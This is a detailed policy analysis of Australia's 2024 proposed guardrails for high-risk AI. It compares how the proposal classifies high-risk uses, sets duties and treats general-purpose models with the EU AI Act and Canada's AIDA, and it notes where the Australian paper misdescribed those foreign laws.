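# Australia's 2024 AI guardrails plan compared with the EU AI Act and Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

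## The three plans as they stood in September 2024

In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the Australian Government Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed ten legal duties, which it called guardrails, for organisations that develop or deploy artificial intelligence (AI) in high-risk settings. The department drew mainly on the European Union's AI Act and Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). It wanted the guardrails to be interoperable with both, meaning that work a company does to comply with one set of rules would also count towards compliance with the others.

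When the Australian paper came out, only the EU had a statute in force. Canada had a bill before a parliamentary committee, and the minister had proposed amendments that Parliament had not adopted. Australia had a consultation paper that left many questions open. Neither AIDA nor the Australian guardrails became law.

### The proposals paper

Public comment on the paper opened when it was published on 5 September 2024 and closed on 4 October, according to *Taking responsibility*, a briefing from the law firm MinterEllison (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024). By 17 October the government had published 275 submissions online.

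The paper followed more than a year of consultation. The government issued a discussion paper in 2023, and in its interim response of January 2024 it reported a broad consensus that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough to prevent harm. It then set up a temporary AI Expert Group to advise the department on mandatory rules. The group's members had expertise in law, ethics, technology and the values of Australia's First Nations peoples. One member, University of Sydney professor Kimberlee Weatherall, welcomed the paper in the ADM+S Centre's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024) the day after the minister, Ed Husic, released it.

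The department argued for new law because it saw two gaps in existing law. Much Australian law deals with harm after it has happened, through complaints and litigation. Much of it also falls on deployers, the organisations that supply or use an AI system in a product or service, while few rules reach developers, who design, build, train or adapt the system. The department argued that this approach was poorly suited to a technology whose harms can spread quickly and whose workings are hard to inspect afterwards. It preferred preventive duties, which apply before anyone is exposed to the system, and noted that Australia already regulates medicines and medical devices this way. Low-risk uses such as parcel routing or weather monitoring would be exempt from the new duties.

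The proposals themselves had three parts:

- a way of deciding what is high-risk, through six principles for judging particular uses and a separate category for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which people can use or adapt for many purposes;
- the ten guardrails, which begin with a published accountability process and end with a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the legal requirements before it goes on the market;
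- three ways of giving the guardrails legal force, namely amending existing laws one at a time, passing a framework statute for other laws to refer to, or passing a single AI Act with its own regulator.

The department did not choose among the three legal routes. It also asked the public sixteen questions, including such basic ones as whether a list of uses would work better than principles, whether Australia should ban any uses outright, and whether the guardrails should cover every GPAI model. While the government decided, businesses could follow a Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which the department had written to be consistent with the guardrails.

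### The EU AI Act

Most governments that have responded to AI have issued ethics guidelines and other non-binding recommendations. The EU chose binding rules instead, as the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021. According to the European Parliament's page *Artificial intelligence act*, Parliament adopted the law in March 2024, the Council endorsed it in May, it was signed on 13 June, and the EU's Official Journal published it on 12 July. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, five weeks before the Australian paper came out.

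The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose, and the duties grow with the risk. It prohibits the practices in the highest risk category. The European Parliament's *EU AI Act*, a guide for the general public, gives examples including manipulating vulnerable people, "social scoring" (classifying people by their behaviour, status or personal characteristics) and real-time facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions for law enforcement.

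The next category, high-risk systems, is legal but subject to most of the Act's duties. Providers (the EU's nearest word for developers) must have these systems assessed before sale and throughout their life. A system can be high-risk in two ways, and the difference matters for the timetable discussed below. Under Article 6(1) and Annex I, it can be high-risk because of its role in a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a car, a lift or a medical device. Under Article 6(2) and Annex III, it can be high-risk because of the field in which people use it, such as hiring, education, law enforcement or border control.

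At the next level down, the concern is only that people may not realise what they are dealing with, so the Act requires information and transparency. Deepfakes, for example, must be labelled. Everything else counts as minimal risk. EUbusiness says that most AI systems, including spam filters and recommender systems, fall into this group and that the Act places no obligations on them.

The EU AI Act has separate rules for GPAI models, because rules based on how a system is used are hard to apply to a model with no particular use. A summary by the European Parliament (2024) describes two levels. Some rules apply to GPAI models in general, and stricter ones apply to models with "high-impact capabilities" that could pose a systemic risk, the Act's term for harm large enough to affect the whole EU market or society at large. Parliament's public guide gives GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023,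 as an example of a model that might pose such a risk. OpenAI would have to evaluate it thoroughly and report serious incidents to the Commission.

### AIDA's two versions

Canada's government introduced AIDA in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also dealt with consumer privacy. AIDA's main duties applied to "high-impact" systems, the Canadian counterpart of the EU's high-risk class. The drafters left the criteria for "high-impact" to regulations that the government would write after the bill passed.

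Canada's bill had a serious gap in how it defined high-impact systems. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2023) pointed out that most of the bill's obligations depended on whether a system was high-impact. An article on the legal site Mondaq added that each organisation would have had to assess this for itself without a clear definition. A company might therefore not have been able to tell from the bill whether those obligations applied to it.

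The second version of AIDA came on 28 November 2023, when the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent a House of Commons committee the full text of the government's amendments. The bill had passed second reading and had been with the committee since April (Fasken, *Bill C-27*, 2023). Champagne's department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), published the amendments with a long explanation. Champagne wrote that stakeholders and parliamentarians had most consistently asked for more clarity.

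In response to that request, the amendments added a schedule of seven classes of use: employment decisions, decisions about services to individuals, biometrics, online content moderation and ranking, health care and emergency services, courts and tribunals, and policing. A system would be high-impact if one of its intended uses fell within a class, and the cabinet could change the classes by regulation. The amendments also defined general-purpose systems and set duties specific to them. They divided responsibilities among those who build models, those who make systems available and those who run them, and they moved investigative powers from the minister to an AI and Data Commissioner.

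Canada also aimed to bring AIDA closer to the EU Act. Businesses had complained about the cost of working under different definitions in different countries, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada named several changes that answered the complaint. Duties would begin only when a system went on the market or into use, as in the EU Act. New rules on substantially modified systems and a requirement for a written accountability framework also followed the EU. The department compared the framework to the EU's "quality management system". Australia's two models were therefore not independent of each other. Where the guardrails agree with both, the agreement may mean less than it seems to, since Canada had already edited its bill to match a European text that was not yet final.

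Most of what Australia took from Canada came from amendments to AIDA that a minister had proposed to a committee but that had never been adopted. The Australian department cited these amendments for its accountability guardrail, for the duty to share information about models along the supply chain, and for its definition of a GPAI model. Its table of Canadian high-impact uses reproduces the schedule of November 2023.

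### Why Australia looked abroad

The department wrote that the guardrails "have drawn on the work and development of the EU's AI Act" and of AIDA. It also looked at other countries, and took a reporting duty for the training of very large models partly from a US executive order. But when it explained what interoperability meant, it singled out the EU and Canada.

The department gave several reasons for wanting to align its rules with foreign ones. Alignment would reduce the regulatory burden on Australian firms that export to countries with AI laws, and make foreign businesses more willing to invest. It would help to avoid a regulatory "race to the bottom", in which lax rules fail to keep systems safe at home or overseas. It would also save work for industry and government, because developers abroad build most of the highly capable GPAI models that Australians use. The department also said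 that Australians expect at least the protections that people in comparable countries have.

Not all of these reasons support closely matching foreign rules. Avoiding a race to the bottom requires rules of some strength, but Australia's could be quite unlike the EU's. The arguments about exports and imported models do support a close match, but they depend on there being a foreign law to match. The EU had such a law in 2024 but Canada did not, so Australian exporters had no Canadian AI duties to comply with and any saving from matching Canada's rules was hypothetical. The department did not estimate the savings in either case.

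The government wished to "harmonise with emerging legal standards where it can", but only while "preserving Australia's local needs and context". It named three needs, all concerning First Nations peoples: Caring for Country (looking after ancestral lands and waters), Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property, and Indigenous Data Sovereignty (Indigenous peoples' control over data about them). One current grievance was that developers had trained image generators on First Nations artworks without the artists' permission, and sellers were reportedly offering the resulting imitations online. The department therefore included Indigenous data and cultural property in its guardrail on data governance. Neither the EU nor the Canadian text was likely to have a ready equivalent, so a company that had complied in Europe would probably have had extra work to do to meet this guardrail. The department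 did not discuss how far Australia's rules could differ from foreign ones and still be interoperable with them.

### Where the paper misdescribed its models

Australia's plan depended on fitting in with foreign law, so it needed an accurate account of that law, but the paper's account had several faults. Most visibly, the department wrote that the EU Act was "awaiting final publication in the Official Journal", relying on a web page it had consulted on 5 July 2024. The Act was published a week later. When the paper was released, the Act had been public for almost eight weeks and in force for five. The department qualified the statement with "at the time of writing", but it had updated other passages, one of which mentions a government policy released on 15 August.

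The department made a worse mistake in the timetable when it said that high-risk duties would apply 36 months after the Act's entry into force, without distinguishing between kinds of high-risk system. Article 113, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces as passed, made the Act generally applicable from 2 August 2026, 24 months after entry into force. It set a 36-month period for Article 6(1) systems, which are tied to product safety law. The general date applied to the duties for Annex III uses, which include hiring and credit scoring.

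| Part of the Act | The department's account | The Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 6 months | 2 February 2025 (6 months) |
| Rules for GPAI models | 12 months | 2 August 2025 (12 months) |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 36 months | 2 August 2026 (24 months) |
| High-risk systems under Article 6(1) | 36 months | 2 August 2027 (36 months) |

Eunews (2024) gave the same blanket figure of 36 months as the department in May, and Parliament's public guide still does, in a list worded almost identically to the Australian one. The department probably got the figure from that guide, but this is a guess because the surviving copy is a later edition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) had correctly separated the Annex III date from the Annex I date in March, six months before the Australian paper. It also treats nine months as the deadline for drafting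 codes of practice for GPAI models, whereas the department described it as when the codes would apply.

The mistake would have led an Australian company selling CV-screening software in Europe to plan for August 2027, a year later than the law then required. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the Annex III duties now start on 2 December 2027, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The company would therefore have been ready in time, but only because the law changed.

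The department also made some smaller errors. It said the European Council, the meeting of heads of government, approved the Act in May 2024, but the approval came from the Council of the EU, which is made up of national ministers. It dated Bill C-27 to November 2021, seven months before the government introduced it. It also cited section 7(1)(g) of AIDA for the duty to make AI-generated content detectable, but linked to the 2022 bill, where section 7 covers the self-assessment of whether a system is high-impact. The detectability duty exists only in the amendments.

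A more substantial misreading of Canada's plan concerns how AIDA would overlap with other laws. The department cited AIDA as a model for avoiding duplication, and wrote that its high-risk concept excludes AI systems already subject to similar oversight. The amendments exclude medical devices. For other fields, the cabinet would have to consider whether existing law regulates a use adequately before it added, changed or removed a class. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada expected AIDA to apply alongside privacy and human rights law and to fill the gaps in them. An Australian AI Act with the broad exclusions the department described would have covered less than the Canadian bill it was modelled on.

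## Which uses of AI count as high-risk

In all three plans, most of the duties depended on whether a use of AI was high-risk. The EU and Canada listed the high-risk uses. Australia proposed that companies decide by weighing six principles, and asked the public whether it should write a list instead.

### The two lists

Annex III of the EU AI Act names eight areas, such as employment and law enforcement, and specific uses within each. A system used in one of these areas is high-risk only if its intended purpose matches a listed use. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive, and the Commission can change it only by a formal procedure and under set conditions.

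The AIDA amendments also defined high-risk AI by intended use, but their seven classes were broader than the EU's. The Australian Government Department of Industry, Science and Resources set the EU and Canadian lists side by side in an attachment to its paper. It also summarised them in a table in the main text, and asked whether the uses in that table applied equally to Australia. The table leaves out parts of both lists.

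| Field | EU Annex III | AIDA amendments | Australian summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Critical infrastructure | Yes | No | Yes |
| Education | Yes | No | Yes |
| Employment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Services to individuals | Public benefits, credit, life and health insurance, emergency calls | Any decision on whether to serve someone, how, at what cost or in what order; health care and emergency services | Yes |
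| Law enforcement | Five specific uses | Any use that helps officers exercise their powers | Yes |
| Migration and borders | Yes | No | No |
| Courts and tribunals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Online content moderation and ranking | No | Yes | No |

Canada's list had fewer classes than the EU's, but several were broader than their EU counterparts, so a use without its own class could still have been covered. Canada had no class for migration, for example, but its class for courts and tribunals would probably have covered an AI system that helped a tribunal decide an asylum claim. Its class for services might have covered university admissions.

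The omissions from the Australian summary matter because the department asked for comment on that version. People who read only the main text would not have learned that the EU regulates AI in asylum decisions, or that Canada planned to regulate the ranking of social media posts. The second omission is odd, because the department's own examples of harm to society include algorithms that push racist and misogynistic content at young people.

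### The six principles

Under the department's proposal, anyone deciding whether a use is high-risk would have to consider the risk of:

- (a) unjustified harm to a person's rights under Australian human rights law, and under Australia's international human rights obligations;
- (b) harm to a person's physical or mental health or safety;
- (c) adverse legal effects on a person, defamation, or effects of similar significance;
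- (d) harm to groups of people, or to the collective rights of cultural groups;
- (e) harm to the wider Australian economy, society, environment and rule of law.

Principle (f) is the severity and extent of all these harms, including how likely they are, how many people they would affect, and whether some groups would suffer more than others.

The department argued for principles because they are flexible. A list can catch harmless systems that fall within a listed use, and it can miss uses its drafters did not foresee. Principles apply to a new technology as soon as it appears. The advantage of a list is certainty, since a company can look up its product and know whether it counts as high-risk. The department accepted that some people would want that certainty, and suggested that a list could go into an AI statute or official guidance.

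The department also wrote that its principles were similar to the EU's and Canada's, and that this would help interoperability. The principles are similar, but different people would apply them. EU lawmakers weighed risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when they wrote Annex III, so a company only has to compare its product's intended purpose with that list. In Canada, the cabinet would have weighed such risks whenever it changed the classes. In Australia, each company would have weighed them for each system, and two companies with the same product could have reached different answers.

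Another problem is that principle (f) lets a company take into account how well it has already reduced the risk. Human oversight is an obvious way to reduce risk, but it is also one of the ten guardrails. A company could therefore reason that its system is not high-risk because people supervise it, and that the law does not require it to keep supervising. Under the European Commission's draft, human involvement does not take a use off the high-risk list, so a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by adding a human reviewer.

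### Whose rights, and under what law

The EU could build its definition on the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects privacy and personal data, among other rights. According to the department, Canada used the Canadian Human Rights Act to develop its classes, focusing on discrimination and biased outputs. Australia has no federal charter of rights, and its federal human rights legislation deals largely with discrimination based on age, disability, race or sex. Principle (a) therefore also refers to Australia's obligations under treaties, including the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Canada's amendments would also have required the cabinet to consider human rights treaties when it changed the classes.

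Treaties are harder for a company to apply than a statute. The Human Technology Institute's *Submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2024) therefore suggested defining human rights by reference to the Human Rights (Parliamentary Scrutiny) Act 2011, which already identifies the rights that Australia recognises. The institute is part of the University of Technology Sydney, and its co-director Edward Santow sat on the government's AI Expert Group. The submission also objected to the words "without justification" in principle (a), because they imply that a good enough reason can excuse any interference with a right. Some rights, such as freedom from torture and from slavery, allow no exceptions.

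Principle (c) also makes up for the missing charter. Australians' rights are spread across employment law, administrative law and other fields, and a principle about legal effects could cover all of them. The department modelled it on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or "similarly significant" effects on someone. The Australian version is wider because it does not require the machine to decide alone, but narrower because it counts only adverse effects. The Human Technology Institute wanted the department to use the GDPR's wording, partly for interoperability and because the government had already agreed to put the same phrase into Australia's Privacy Act. The Institute also could not see why the department had singled out defamation.

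Principles (d) and (e) go furthest beyond the EU and Canadian lists, whose entries mostly concern decisions about individuals. The department wrote principle (d) with First Nations people and other marginalised groups in mind. For principle (e), it gave the example of a badly designed system for automating environmental approvals, which could harm the Country that First Nations people care for. Such a system does not obviously fit either Annex III or the Canadian schedule. The department also asked how the principles could better capture harms to First Nations people. The institute deferred to First Nations organisations on this question and recommended that the government consult them when drafting the law.

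### Exemptions and the profiling rule

The EU has its own remedy for lists that catch too much. Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, provided that the system is meant to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
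- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

The provider judges this for itself. The original text, which the European Commission's *Article 6* reproduces, requires it to document its reasoning and register the system. The authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules. The Australian department thought a similar mechanism might suit Australia. The Canadian schedule had only specific exclusions, such as one for using biometric data to check a person's identity with their consent.

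Under Article 6(3) of the EU Act, a provider cannot use these exemptions for a system "referred to in Annex III" if it profiles individuals. The department misread this to mean that the Act always treats an AI system as high-risk if it profiles individuals, and called the rule a "catch-all provision" for social scoring. The rule does not make unlisted systems high-risk. For example, a film recommendation service profiles its users' tastes, but it is not in Annex III, so the rule does not affect it. Social scoring is also a poor example, because the Act bans it.

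The mistake may come from an earlier draft of the Act. The version on Algolia's *Article 6* omits the words "referred to in Annex III" from the sentence on profiling. If Australia had copied the rule as the department described it, the guardrails would have applied to much of online advertising and to most services that personalise what people see.

The department also overstated the EU's rule on product safety, writing that AI products that are part of a safety system are always high-risk. Article 6(1) applies only if the system is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these rules now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than in the Act as passed.

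The department proposed treating defence and national security uses of AI separately from civilian uses, as it said the EU and the United States do. The Human Technology Institute opposed any blanket exemption and wanted an independent body to decide on exceptions case by case. It pointed to Australia's work safety law, under which the head of the defence force can, with a minister's approval, exempt particular activities from particular provisions but not from the whole Act.

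### Banned uses

Article 5 of the EU Act as passed prohibited eight practices. They include manipulation, social scoring, using profiling alone to predict that someone will commit a crime, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images online, and inferring emotions at work or in education except for medical or safety reasons.

Canada's amendments had no equivalent to the EU's explicit list of unacceptable AI systems. A witness before the House of Commons committee drew this contrast and judged the EU's thresholds to be stronger, according to testimony on openparliament.ca.

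The Australian department asked about bans but proposed none. The Human Technology Institute suggested giving a minister the power to prohibit a technology that unjustifiably restricts human rights. Its example was facial recognition that supposedly detects a person's emotions or sexual orientation, when it is used to make important decisions about people. A minister could ban a technology faster than Parliament could, but companies would not know in advance which technologies might be banned.

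The Australian Information Industry Association's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) offered a "blacklist" of four practices that closely follows the EU's bans but is worded more narrowly. For example, it covers emotion recognition at work only for "strictly punitive purposes". The association, which represents the technology industry, also described the four practices as examples of high-risk uses. If it meant this literally, Australian companies could have engaged in practices banned in the EU as long as they followed the guardrails.

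The EU's amendments of July 2026 added bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Both bans take effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The Australian paper had described both harms at some length, and reported that nearly 150,000 new deepfake pornographic videos appeared on the 40 most used sites for them in the first nine months of 2023. By October 2024 Australia had updated its criminal law to deal with deepfake pornography, as the Australian Information Industry Association noted.

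### Four examples under three sets of rules

The department illustrated its principles with examples from workplaces and shops, and the same examples can test the EU and Canadian lists. The EU results below rely largely on the European Commission's draft guidelines, which are not binding. The Canadian results are interpretations of a schedule that no court or regulator ever applied.

The Australian department considered it high-risk to use AI to scan CVs and determine who is suitable for a job, because this can shut people out of work and discriminate against whole groups. Annex III of the EU AI Act also covers the filtering of job applications, and Canada's employment class covers recruitment and hiring. Under the Commission's draft, a tool that ranks candidates is high-risk even if recruiters can overrule it, but a tool that only organises the contents of CVs in a searchable database is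 exempt.

The Australian department says automated rostering "could" be high-risk, for example if the system ignored an employee's caring duties. In the EU, the classification depends mainly on the data the system uses. The Commission's draft treats a scheduler as high-risk if it ranks workers by punctuality, customer ratings or how often they decline shifts. Allocating tasks by stated availability or professional licence generally falls outside the list. The Australian example does not fit this test well, because the harm comes from information the system ignores. Such a system might still be high-risk in the EU if it significantly changed someone's regular hours, because the draft counts that as a decision about the terms of employment. Canada's class does not mention rostering, but it covers decisions on pay, and a casual worker's pay depends on the roster.

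**Payroll pre-filling.** The department thought that a system that fills in payroll data from existing attendance records was unlikely to be high-risk. The closest case in the Commission's draft is a system that compiles attendance records into monthly reports for managers. It falls within Annex III but is exempt as a preparatory task because it does not score or flag anyone. A payroll tool would probably be exempt too, although its provider might have to document and register the exemption. The Canadian class included AI "in matters relating to" employment decisions, including remuneration. Read literally, that might have covered the payroll tool.

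Several large Australian retailers had been trialling facial recognition in their shops to combat theft and anti-social behaviour. The department listed the relevant principles, including the risks to privacy and of discrimination, but did not say whether this use was high-risk.

The EU's list is clearer about facial recognition in shops. It covers systems that identify people by comparing their biometric data with a database, without their active involvement. A ceiling camera that checks shoppers against images of suspected thieves appears to fit. The EU's ban on real-time facial recognition would not apply, because it concerns law enforcement, but the shop would still have to comply with data protection law. A camera at the entrance is a less certain case. Under the Commission's draft, a system that checks for banned fans at a stadium gate is not high-risk, because people actively step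 in front of it, and a retailer might argue the same about its door. Canada's biometric class did not depend on whether people were actively involved, so it would probably have covered both cameras.

The principles were clear about whether CV screening counted as high-risk, and fairly clear about payroll. For the two cases where a business would most need guidance, they only listed factors to weigh.

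### What the submissions wanted

The Australian Information Industry Association found the principles too ambiguous, and asked whether a use would be high-risk if it met one, several or all of them. The department had said that companies should consider the principles "as a whole", so it did not intend a simple test of meeting any one principle or all of them. But it set no threshold, and the association was right that a company could not tell how much risk would make a use high-risk.

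The association's remedy is harder to defend. It wanted to combine principles with a short list, and to count a system as high-risk only when it posed a "clear and imminent threat of harm". A biased system that turns someone down for a job or a loan does serious harm, but few people would call that an imminent threat. Read strictly, this test would exclude much of what the EU and Canada put on their lists.

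The Human Technology Institute preferred principles to a list and gave two examples of how a list could go wrong. A tool that manages stationery in a hospital would be high-risk if the list included all of health care. A supermarket tool that matches customers' faces to their social media profiles might be left out because supermarkets seem harmless. These are good objections to a list of sectors, but the EU lists uses. Annex III does not include health care as a whole, so it does not cover the stationery tool, and its biometrics entry applies in supermarkets as much as anywhere else. The first objection applies more strongly to Canada, whose class covered AI "in matters relating to" health care.

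The institute also predicted fierce debate about where each category on a list would begin and end. Events in Europe have borne this out. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk systems by 2 February 2026, but it did not open consultation on a draft until 19 May, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The draft's chapter on Annex III alone runs to more than 140 pages. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) reported that the final version was due by the end of the year. Still, principles would hardly have needed less explanation, since an Australian regulator would have had to interpret phrases such as "adverse impacts" instead of a fixed list of uses like the Commission's.

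The Law Council of Australia's *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024) also called for a flexible framework that could adapt to future technology. But neither the institute nor the industry association wanted principles alone. The institute proposed treating a list of risky contexts as one factor among several, including a system's likely public benefits. A listed use would then have been presumed high-risk, though not conclusively, whereas in the EU a listed use is high-risk unless an exemption applies.

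The institute accepted that even conscientious companies would misjudge their own systems under this approach. It therefore proposed letting companies ask a regulator to confirm or correct their assessments, and letting the government require them to do so in some fields, such as weapons.

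## Duties, general-purpose models and enforcement

An organisation with a high-risk AI system would have had to meet all ten guardrails, although most of them set different duties for developers and deployers. The Australian Government Department of Industry, Science and Resources cited particular EU or Canadian provisions for six of the ten. It mentioned the EU Act for guardrail 10 without naming an article, and cited no foreign law for guardrails 2, 5 and 7.

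### The guardrails and their sources

| Guardrail | Foreign law cited | What the foreign texts contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish an accountability process | EU Article 17; AIDA amendments s. 12 | Similar duties, but no publication |
| 2. Manage risks | None | Similar duties in EU Article 9 and AIDA amendments ss. 10–11 |
| 3. Protect systems and govern data | EU Articles 10 and 53 | Article 10 matches; Article 53 covers only GPAI models |
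| 4. Test, then monitor in use | EU Article 72 | Monitoring only |
| 5. Keep humans able to intervene | None | Similar duties in EU Article 14 and AIDA amendments ss. 10–11 |
| 6. Tell people about AI decisions, chatbots and AI-made content | EU Article 50; AIDA s. 7(1)(g) | Notice of decisions is in EU Article 26; Canada's chatbot rule is in s. 6 |
| 7. Let people challenge outcomes | None | Partial overlap with EU Articles 85 and 86 |
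| 8. Share information along the supply chain | EU Articles 13 and 26; AIDA amendments s. 9(1)(c) | Similar duties |
| 9. Keep records | EU Articles 12 and 53; US executive order | EU Article 11 is closer on records, and Article 55 on incidents |
| 10. Assess conformity | EU Act, no article | EU Article 43 |

Most of the citations to the EU Act are sound, but the one for guardrail 9 is to Article 12, which requires high-risk systems to log events automatically while they run. The records the department wanted, such as design specifications and descriptions of datasets, belong to the technical documentation in Article 11. A company checking whether its EU records would meet the Australian guardrail could therefore have looked at its event logs instead of its technical documentation.

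In guardrail 1, the department asked organisations to publish their accountability process, which neither the EU AI Act nor Canada's proposed Act required. EU providers must document their quality management system, and Canadian organisations would have had to give the regulator their accountability framework on request. The department was inconsistent about publication, first limiting it to cases where it is in the public interest and then requiring it of every organisation.

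Bloch and Orban (2024) pointed out in *Preparing for voluntary standards and mandatory legislation* that only guardrail 10 differs in substance from the Voluntary AI Safety Standard. It requires conformity assessment, whereas the tenth voluntary guardrail covers stakeholder engagement. A business that followed the standard to prepare for the law would have had no practice at conformity assessment, which is probably the most formal of the ten duties. The department left open whether developers, outside firms or government bodies would do the assessing. It wanted organisations to repeat the assessment periodically and after any change that significantly affected compliance.

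### What Australia added and left out

Of the three plans, Australia's would have done the most for people who wanted to contest a decision. Guardrail 7 would have required deployers to set up an internal complaints process for people harmed by a high-risk system, make someone responsible for human intervention, and give complainants enough information to argue their case. Under Article 85 of the EU Act, anyone can complain to a public authority about a breach of the Act. Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on most kinds of Annex III system significantly affects them. Neither article requires the deployer to hear an appeal, although the GDPR gives people a right to contest some fully automated decisions. In Canada, operators would have had to let users give feedback on a system's performance, but a rejected job applicant is not usually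 a user of the hiring software.

Australia's plan was less demanding about labelling. Guardrail 6 covered chatbots that are not identified as AI and AI-made content that people cannot recognise, but only where the system was high-risk or general-purpose. The EU's equivalent duties apply regardless of risk, and Smuha treats them as a separate category. The department wrote that the Canadian duties also applied to all AI systems, but in the amendments that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada published, only the chatbot rule does. The rule on AI-made content covers only general-purpose systems. A tool that only clones voices would therefore have had to mark its output in the EU but not in Canada. In Australia, it would have depended on whether the tool was high-risk under the six principles.

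The department took its "best efforts" standard for marking content from Canada, because watermarks and similar techniques are still unreliable. But it dropped part of the Canadian test, under which developers would have had to try to make the output recognisable to members of the public, either unaided or with free software. Australian developers would only have had to try to ensure that the output "can be detected", so a detector that only the developer owned might have been enough.

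Guardrail 9 would have required any organisation training a large, state-of-the-art general-purpose AI model with potentially dangerous capabilities to disclose the training run to the Australian government. The department modelled this duty on President Biden's executive order of October 2023, not on EU or Canadian rules. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The department did not say whether the duty would cover training runs outside Australia. A duty limited to runs in Australia would have produced few reports, because developers abroad build most of the highly capable models.

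Three EU duties have no full equivalent among the guardrails:

- **The rights impact assessment.** Under Article 27, public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They must also send the results to the authorities. Guardrail 2 would have covered some of the same ground, because it requires organisations to consider impacts on people and communities before use, but nobody would have had to report the findings.
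- **The public register.** The EU Act requires providers to enter most Annex III systems in an EU database, much of which is open to the public. Canada chose a different method, a plain-language description of each high-impact system on a public website. Australia proposed neither.
- **Incident reports to a regulator.** Guardrail 8 requires deployers to tell the developer when something goes wrong. In the EU, providers must report serious incidents to the authorities. In Canada, an operator whose system had caused serious harm would have had to switch it off until it had fixed the problem, and report to the AI and Data Commissioner. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada meant this to include near misses.

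The lack of a requirement to report incidents is the most serious of these gaps. The department's main argument for new law was that AI harms can spread quickly, yet an Australian regulator would have had no regular way of learning about them. It could have requested a company's records only if it had a reason to.

### Developers and deployers

The department wanted to give each task to whoever could best control the risk. An organisation could be a developer, a deployer or both. Developers would test models and document the training data. Deployers would watch for new risks, train the staff who oversee the system and deal with complaints.

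These roles differ from the EU's. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as someone who develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, and a deployer as someone who uses one. The Australian definition of a deployer also includes anyone who supplies a system. An Australian firm that resells American recruitment software without changing it would therefore be a deployer, and on a literal reading it would have to handle complaints from job applicants it had never dealt with. In the EU, such a firm would be an importer or distributor, whose main job is to check that the provider has done its work.

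The definition of a developer is just as wide, since it includes anyone who adapts a model. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot (trains it further on its own material) would become a developer. In the EU, a recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* limits the duties of someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model to the modification itself. The department recognised the problem and asked how much a deployer should be able to change before becoming a developer. It noted that in the EU a deployer takes on the provider's duties by substantially modifying a high-risk system or selling it under its own name. Its footnote cites Article 3(4), which only defines "deployer". The rule is in Article 25, which also covers a case the department left out, where someone puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use.

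Canada and Australia both faced the problem of foreign developers ignoring the rules, and Canada proposed a way to handle it. Under AIDA, a company that built a high-impact system around someone else's model would have had to make sure that the model met AIDA's standards. An operator with reasonable grounds to think that those earlier in the supply chain had not done their part would have had to make sure that the work was done. The Australian department did not propose a similar requirement. An Australian deployer could have asked a foreign developer for the information that guardrail 8 requires, but the department's paper does not explain what should happen if the developer refused.

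### Which general-purpose models would have been covered

The ten guardrails would also have applied to general-purpose AI models, regardless of how they were used. The department reasoned that nobody can foresee every use of such a model, and that by the time a risk becomes foreseeable, it may be too late to prevent the harm.

Australia said it based its definition of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model on the AIDA amendments, with changes. The Canadian text covers a system "designed" for use, or for adaptation, in many fields and for many purposes, while the Australian text covers any model "capable" of use or adaptation for "a variety of purposes". The end of the Australian definition, about direct use and integration in other systems, nearly repeats the EU's definition of a general-purpose AI *system*. The EU defines a general-purpose *model* more narrowly, as one that shows "significant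 generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, a condition Australia left out.

The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* gives the example of a logistic regression model, a simple statistical method, that classifies flowers but could be reworked to classify trees. The department counted a model as narrow AI if it needs "re-designing" for other problems and as GPAI if people can "adapt" it, and the bank could not tell the two apart. It feared that low-risk tools would be classed as GPAI by accident. The EU and Canadian definitions would both exclude the flower model, because it was not designed for use in many fields and does not show significant generality.

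The department also contradicted itself about which models the category covered. It introduced the category as one that "relates only to advanced, highly-capable GPAI models", but eleven pages later it proposed to apply the guardrails to all GPAI models. Readers generally took the broader statement as the proposal, including Bloch and Orban and the Victorian Law Reform Commission, whose *Regulating AI* described the coverage as automatic.

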